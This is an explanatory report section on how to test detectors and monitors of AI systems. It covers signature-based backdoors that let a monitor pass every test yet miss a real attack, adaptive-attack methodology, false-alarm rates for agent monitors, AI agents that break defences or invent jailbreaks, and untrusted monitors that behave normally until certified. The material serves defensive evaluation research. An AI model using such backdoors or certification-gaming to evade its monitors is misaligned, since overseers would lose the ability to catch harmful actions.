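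One construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In outline, the trainer adds a component that checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it answers as usual. However many queries time allows, a tester without the key will not find an input on which the honest and altered versions differ, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing a few signed inputs doesn't help the tester produce a new one.

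A monitor with such a backdoor would pass every test. If the operator planted a million harmful actions, the monitor would flag them as reliably as one without the backdoor, because none of them would carry a signature that triggers it. A real attack would carry one and get a low score. Adaptive attacks by outside experts exposed flaws in many image detectors, but here they would find only the monitor's ordinary weaknesses.

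This construction hides the backdoor from people who can only query the model, but somebody who examined the parameters might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction whose backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector with the full parameters and training data. The trainer follows the normal training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. But the proof covers simple networks in which random numbers fix the first stage of processing, and current language models don't work like that. Both constructions also rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

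The theorems apply to backdoors that somebody plants on purpose, and they give no reason to think that ordinary training would produce one by accident. To use the backdoor, the agent would also need the key, or help from someone who has it. A company that trains its own monitor honestly is not in the bank's position. The threat would be more realistic for a company that buys its monitor from an outside supplier or leaves much of the training to AI systems it doesn't trust.

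Goldwasser and colleagues also examined ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may fail, since they built signature backdoors that survive it. A buyer could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed method with properly sampled random numbers, but this works only if the method is standard and the trainer supplies only computing power. Adding random noise to each input can destroy the signal if the buyer knows how large the signal may be. Similarly, a trusted model could reword the agent's messages before the monitor reads them. That would break any signature that depends on exact wording, but the model can't always rewrite an agent's code so freely, and the rewording might remove details the monitor needs.

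## How to test a detector or monitor

Most of the detectors that attackers broke had first passed their designers' tests. After breaking ten of them in 2017, Carlini and Wagner gave designers five recommendations: use the strongest known attacks, show that attackers who know the defence also fail, report the rates of both false alarms and missed attacks, test on harder images than handwritten digits, and release the code. Most of the papers they examined did none of these. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues expanded the advice into a long checklist. They included an item only if it would have exposed flaws in several published tests, and they warned against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item.

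The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) found that most researchers still test AI agents' defences against fixed attacks. Most published tests also leave out the false positive rate, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

### Defining the claim

The tester first needs a precise threat model. For an injection filter, it might be that the attacker writes one email, can download the filter, may try 1,000 versions of the email, and wins if the agent sends private data to an outside address. A threat model like this would have made clear that neither attacker in Karkar and colleagues' tests had full knowledge of the detector.

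The definition of a successful attack should also cover timing. In their tests of web agents, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action before the detector's first alarm. A later alarm may help investigators, but it can't prevent the harm.

The attack should then target the whole system, including the model, the detector, the threshold and any response a user would see. Blacklight's designers left out an attacker who learned from its rejections.

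### Giving the attack a fair chance

An existing attack with its usual settings may fail against a new defence for trivial reasons, because it was designed for other defences. The tester has to find out why it fails and change what it optimises. Roth and colleagues did not do this when they attacked their own noise test. Tramèr and colleagues kept each attack as close to plain gradient descent as possible and added parts only when a simpler version had failed, because faults are easier to find in a simple attack.

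The attacker also needs enough time. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Attacks that don't use gradients can need more than 100,000 queries. Longer tests matter for language models too, because a short test would have missed the failure of Prompt Sandwiching.

No single attack is best against every defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compared three standard attacks on one defended classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 32% under the attack its designers had used, 8% under the second and below 1% under the third. Running similar attacks adds little, so a tester should combine attacks that use gradients, attacks that don't, and attacks developed on a different model. Tests of filters for language models also need human attackers,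 because Nasr and colleagues' contestants succeeded in cases where automated search failed.

The test should use attacks and data that were not used to build the detector. When Grosse and colleagues trained their detector on only one attack, it did badly on a second. Carlini and Wagner found that defences that had been tested only on digits usually did badly on colour pictures, in some cases even against the one-step attack.

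Comparisons between defences can mislead when the attacks are adapted to only one of them. *RATION* (2026), which proposes a way to control what AI agents may do, adapted its attacks to its own system and then replayed them against the others. The paper acknowledges that the other systems may therefore be weaker than the results suggest.

### Checking the attack

If an attack fails, the defence may be robust or the attack may be weak. Two checks help to tell which. First, a larger perturbation budget should never lower the success rate, because the attacker can still use every smaller change. RADAR's results failed this check. Second, an attacker with no limit should always succeed. If each colour value can move by half its range, any picture can become the same plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The designers' test of the speech detector failed this second check.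 The table adds further checks from the 2019 guide.

| Check | Likely problem if the result is different |
|---|---|
| Doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate | The attack stopped too early |
| The attack succeeds when the defence's random choices are fixed | Something other than randomness is blocking the attack |
| The attack succeeds once the protective parts are removed | Another part of the system is stalling it |
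| A newly invented attack succeeds on a defence known to be broken | The new attack may not work on anything |
| Thousands of random changes succeed less often than gradient descent | The gradient is pointing the wrong way |

*RATION* contains a current example of a suspicious result. An attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded less often than the benchmark's fixed attacks, which were written without it. An informed attacker could have reused the fixed attacks, so the lower success rate understates what such an attacker can do. The paper suggests that the fixed attacks were strong because their designers had already refined them against another agent.

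Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the share of items on which at least one attack worked, because separate success rates can understate how often an attacker would succeed. Suppose two attacks each fool a detector on half of the pictures, but on different halves. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every picture.

Zimmermann and colleagues went further and tested the attack itself, by planting an adversarial example for it to find. Their method changes only the network's last layer, which turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a label:

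1. Take a test picture and make many random variants of it, some well inside the perturbation budget and some at its edge.
2. Train a new last layer that separates the two groups without error. Every variant at the edge is now an adversarial example for the original picture.
3. Run the designers' attack on the modified network and record how often it finds an adversarial example.

An attack passes if it finds the planted example at least 95% of the time. It must also do much better than random guessing, because otherwise the planted examples were too easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which they or others had broken, and the designers' attacks failed it for 11 of them. One attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The designers had let some layers of the network keep changing during the attack. The attack found the planted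 example every time once those layers were frozen and it ran for 75 steps instead of 20, and the defended classifier's accuracy fell from the reported 60% to at most 1%.

A detector needs two versions of the test. In the first, the planted examples are ones that the detector accepts. But the detector may rarely flag anything in this artificial setting, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. In the second, the attack has to find an example that the detector flags. One set of designers had attacked only the classifier and not their detector, and their attack scored 26% on the first version and 63% on the second. A new attack that imitated the features of a natural picture scored 99% and cut the system's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

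Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is good. Two faulty evaluations passed it. One passed because the planted examples were too easy to find. In the other, the designers had set the attack to move away from the label the classifier gave instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this flaw because the modified network makes no mistakes on the original pictures. The test also needs adjusting for classifiers whose last step works differently.

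### False alarms when attacks are rare

Overall accuracy is a poor summary of a detector. Carlini and Wagner note that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flagged a normal picture, but worthless if it flagged many. They suggest reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

For a monitor that reads everything an AI agent does, even a 1% false positive rate is usually too high. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, it catches 9.5 harmful actions and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct. Raising the true positive rate to 100% would catch only 0.5 more harmful actions on average. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove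 about 9,900 false alarms, though about 91% of the remaining alarms would still be false.

It therefore makes sense to start from the number of alarms people can investigate. If they can handle 200 per million actions, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.02%, and the tester should report the true positive rate at the threshold that meets this limit. That true positive rate may be far below 95%. Measuring such a low false positive rate also takes a lot of harmless data. In a sample of 1,000 harmless actions, a monitor with a 0.02% rate would probably raise no false alarms, but a monitor with five times that rate would also have more than a one-in-three chance of raising none.

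A second monitor can review the first one's alarms. If the two have the same error rates and their errors are independent, the pair catches about nine of the ten harmful actions and raises only about 100 false alarms. But an unusual harmless action may well set off both. The tester has to run the two together, because multiplying their separate error rates would give too favourable a result.

### What a run of failed attacks shows

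Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get past a filter and none succeeds. If the true success rate p were 1%, the chance of this would be

(1 − p)^300 = 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If 300 attempts to evade a monitor all fail, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. In general, when every attempt fails, the limit is about three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. A limit of 1% may not be very reassuring. If the true rate were that high and a service received 10,000 such attempts a day, about 100 would succeed daily.

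The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Singh (2026) warns in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that related actions within one task do not count as extra trials. Similarly, 300 rewordings of the same idea may provide little more evidence than one, and an automated search that revises a single injection 300 times counts as one search.

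The limit also doesn't cover attacks unlike those in the sample. If 300 amateurs fail, a specialist with a new method might still succeed. More attempts of the same kind make the estimate more precise without extending it to other attackers.

Small differences between defences are even harder to establish. Singh calculates that distinguishing a 45% failure rate from a 46% one, with strict limits on error, would take about 23,000 trials on average, but the experiment in question was limited to 40.

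### Letting others retest

Designers can overlook faults in their own tests, so outsiders need to be able to repeat them. When Athalye and colleagues examined the defences of 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to release the code, the exact trained model and a short script that runs the complete defence on one input. They also ask that later papers use the corrected figure for a broken defence, so if its designers reported 99% accuracy and somebody else reduced that to 80%, later papers should compare their results with 80%.

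Published code may not run. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues selected 211 papers that proposed different defences for image classifiers and had public code. They spent a few hours on each and could reproduce only 46. The others failed mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions.

### Can AI run the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they attacked, and each attack needed its own adjustments. Other researchers have still built automatic tests. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), the standard one is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning, which RobustBench uses to rank classifiers. Using the same attacks makes scores comparable. But when Zimmermann and colleagues examined attacks from this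 set that had broken two defences, the attacks failed the test with planted examples, so stronger attacks probably exist.

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model can do a researcher's job of breaking defences against adversarial examples. It gives an AI agent a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and the agent must write a program that alters each picture by no more than a fixed amount. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark has 51 defences with their original research code and 24 from a course whose teachers had rewritten the code to make it easy to follow.

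In March 2025, the best agent on the research code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences and 13 of the 24 course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the exercises (18) but did worse on the research code. Most failures came before the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right remedy, the step that had taken human experts the most thought. The agents cost less than $4 per defence.

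The version published that July reports much better results. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that several agents together broke 37% of the defences with research code and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%, respectively. The benchmark's designers caution that they may have run simplified versions of some defences, so breaking a defence in the benchmark does not prove that the published one is broken.

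Models have improved greatly since then, and they now also invent attacks. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave a coding agent existing attack programs and let it develop new ones. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the new attacks succeeded up to 40% of the time against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety model, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attacking model found serious failures in both Claude models within days, without a human expert.

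The 2020 claim still holds for a fixed program that treats every defence alike, but not in general, because an AI agent can now read a defence's code, form a theory about its weakness and revise the attack, as Tramèr's team did by hand. It is less clear how often agents match the best human attackers. Designers can already use agents to reject weak defences with little effort. But an agent's failure to break a defence is weaker evidence than a success, so a designer who wants to claim that a defence is strong should still have human experts attack it.

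### Why language models are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that security research on language models is making even less measurable progress than research on images did. An image attacker had a clear goal and could change the image only by a limited amount, and anyone could check the result by comparing two labels. A jailbreak attacker wants a harmful answer, which nobody has defined precisely, and may write anything to get it.

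Testers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one, and attackers can also fool them. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge scores them will get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same cases. The output check by Deep and colleagues had this weakness.

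It is also hard to measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and no single test covers everything people use a language model for. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so two teams may unknowingly test different systems. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 found that robustness can fall as well as rise from one version to the next, and recommended that operators repeat their tests after every update.

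Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that stopping a model from ever giving bomb-making instructions might be easier than labelling every picture correctly, since the right response doesn't depend on context. They answer that an attacker can split the request into harmless questions. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of average attacks, but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. They advise researchers who want to understand robustness to choose narrow, exactly defined problems, as image researchers did. They think loose definitions are acceptable for showing that a product in use is dangerous.

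Their argument applies less to injection filters than to jailbreaks, because a tester can check directly whether an injection made a simulated agent send money. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses such simulations to test ten defences on five models, with an attacker that adapts to each defence but has no access to its parameters. Fixed attacks often made the defences look better than they were. Agents were especially vulnerable when the user described the task vaguely, presumably because it is harder to tell which actions the user wanted.

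### Official guidance

CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, has published lessons from its experiments on prompt injection. It concludes that evaluators must keep extending shared tests and adapt their evaluations to the system, because a system that resists known attacks may fail against new ones. CAISI also worked with UK AISI, several AI companies and the security firm Gray Swan to analyse a public contest in which people attacked 13 frontier models. It recommends such contests as a better guide to how defences will fare against real attackers. Official methods are still developing, and in a January notice in the Federal Register (2026), CAISI asked outsiders for advice on how to secure AI agents and measure their security.

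UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from February 2025, sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan for evaluating safeguards against misuse by people. In May 2025, UK AISI added a worked example in which an imaginary developer tests each safeguard separately, combines the results to estimate how much effort a malicious user would need, and then estimates how much misuse that effort would deter.

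Testing the parts separately is a compromise, because UK AISI considers it often impractical to test everything at once. Separate tests can miss correlated errors, since an attacker may find one method that defeats several safeguards. A developer who tests the parts separately should therefore also run at least some attacks on the complete system, to check the combined estimate.

### What changes for monitors of AI

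The threat model for a monitor of AI agents should treat the agent as the attacker and state what it knows about the monitor, how many tries it gets, what it learns from each one and what happens after an alarm. Testers can then run two tests and report both results. In the first, the people or models playing the schemer may study the monitor and practise against it, which gives a cautious estimate of how well the monitor works. In the second, they get only the knowledge, tries and feedback that a deployed agent would have. An operator who saw only the first result might discard a monitor that works well against an agent with a single try. The second result is only as reliable as the assumptions about what the agent doesn't know.

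Versions of the sanity checks still apply to monitors, although there is no perturbation budget to vary. An attacker given more knowledge, tries or preparation should never do worse. The model playing the schemer should also be able to complete the harmful task with the monitor switched off. If it can't, a low success rate may show only that the model wasn't capable enough. Testers could borrow Zimmermann and colleagues' idea of planting a weakness, by giving the attacking team a copy of the monitor with a known blind spot. If the team doesn't find it, its failure against the real monitor is weak evidence that the monitor works.

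Real examples of scheming are scarce, so evaluators have to measure the true positive rate on staged attacks. They should report who or what staged the attacks, because this made a large difference in AISI's tests.

The rule about releasing everything also needs to change, because future models may learn from the published details that help outsiders find faults. A developer can instead give independent testers full access in confidence and publish the method and the error rates. UK AISI has examined the related question of how well the software industry's practices for reporting vulnerabilities would work for AI safeguards.

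### What changes for untrusted monitors

A test of an untrusted monitor has to measure its willingness to report harmful actions as well as its ability to recognise them. If the monitor misses harmful actions, the operator learns that it is unreliable, whatever the reason. Catching them shows that it can recognise those actions, but it might still choose not to report others later.

Singh put a number on this problem for any system that someone certifies once and then stops checking. Suppose an adversary can behave exactly like a normal system until it is certified. Then, however clever the test,

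expected extra failures ≥ H · (v − p) · (1 − γ)

H is the number of unchecked trials after certification, v is the adversary's failure rate once it becomes active, and p is a normal system's failure rate. The test certifies a normal system with probability at least 1 − γ. The proof is that the adversary is indistinguishable from a normal system during the test, so it passes just as often, and each later trial adds v − p more expected failures than a normal system would have.

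For a monitor, a failure is a missed harmful action. If an honest monitor misses 5% of harmful actions, a hostile one would miss all of them, and the test passes honest monitors 95% of the time, then 100 harmful actions after certification lead to at least 90 extra misses on average. A longer test doesn't reduce this number unless it also rejects more honest monitors. This is a worst-case result, and it gives no reason to think that a particular monitor is hostile.

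The theorem no longer applies if the operator keeps checking and can withdraw the certificate. With an untrusted monitor, the operator would keep planting harmful actions that the monitor can't recognise as tests, have people or a trusted monitor review a random sample of what the untrusted monitor approved, and remove the untrusted monitor if it misses too many harmful actions.

Singh tested ongoing checks of AI agents against an attacker who could see the checking rule and the current score. A statistical check that could permanently stop the agent reduced security violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks. The stopped agents also completed fewer tasks, so part of the reduction came from doing less work.
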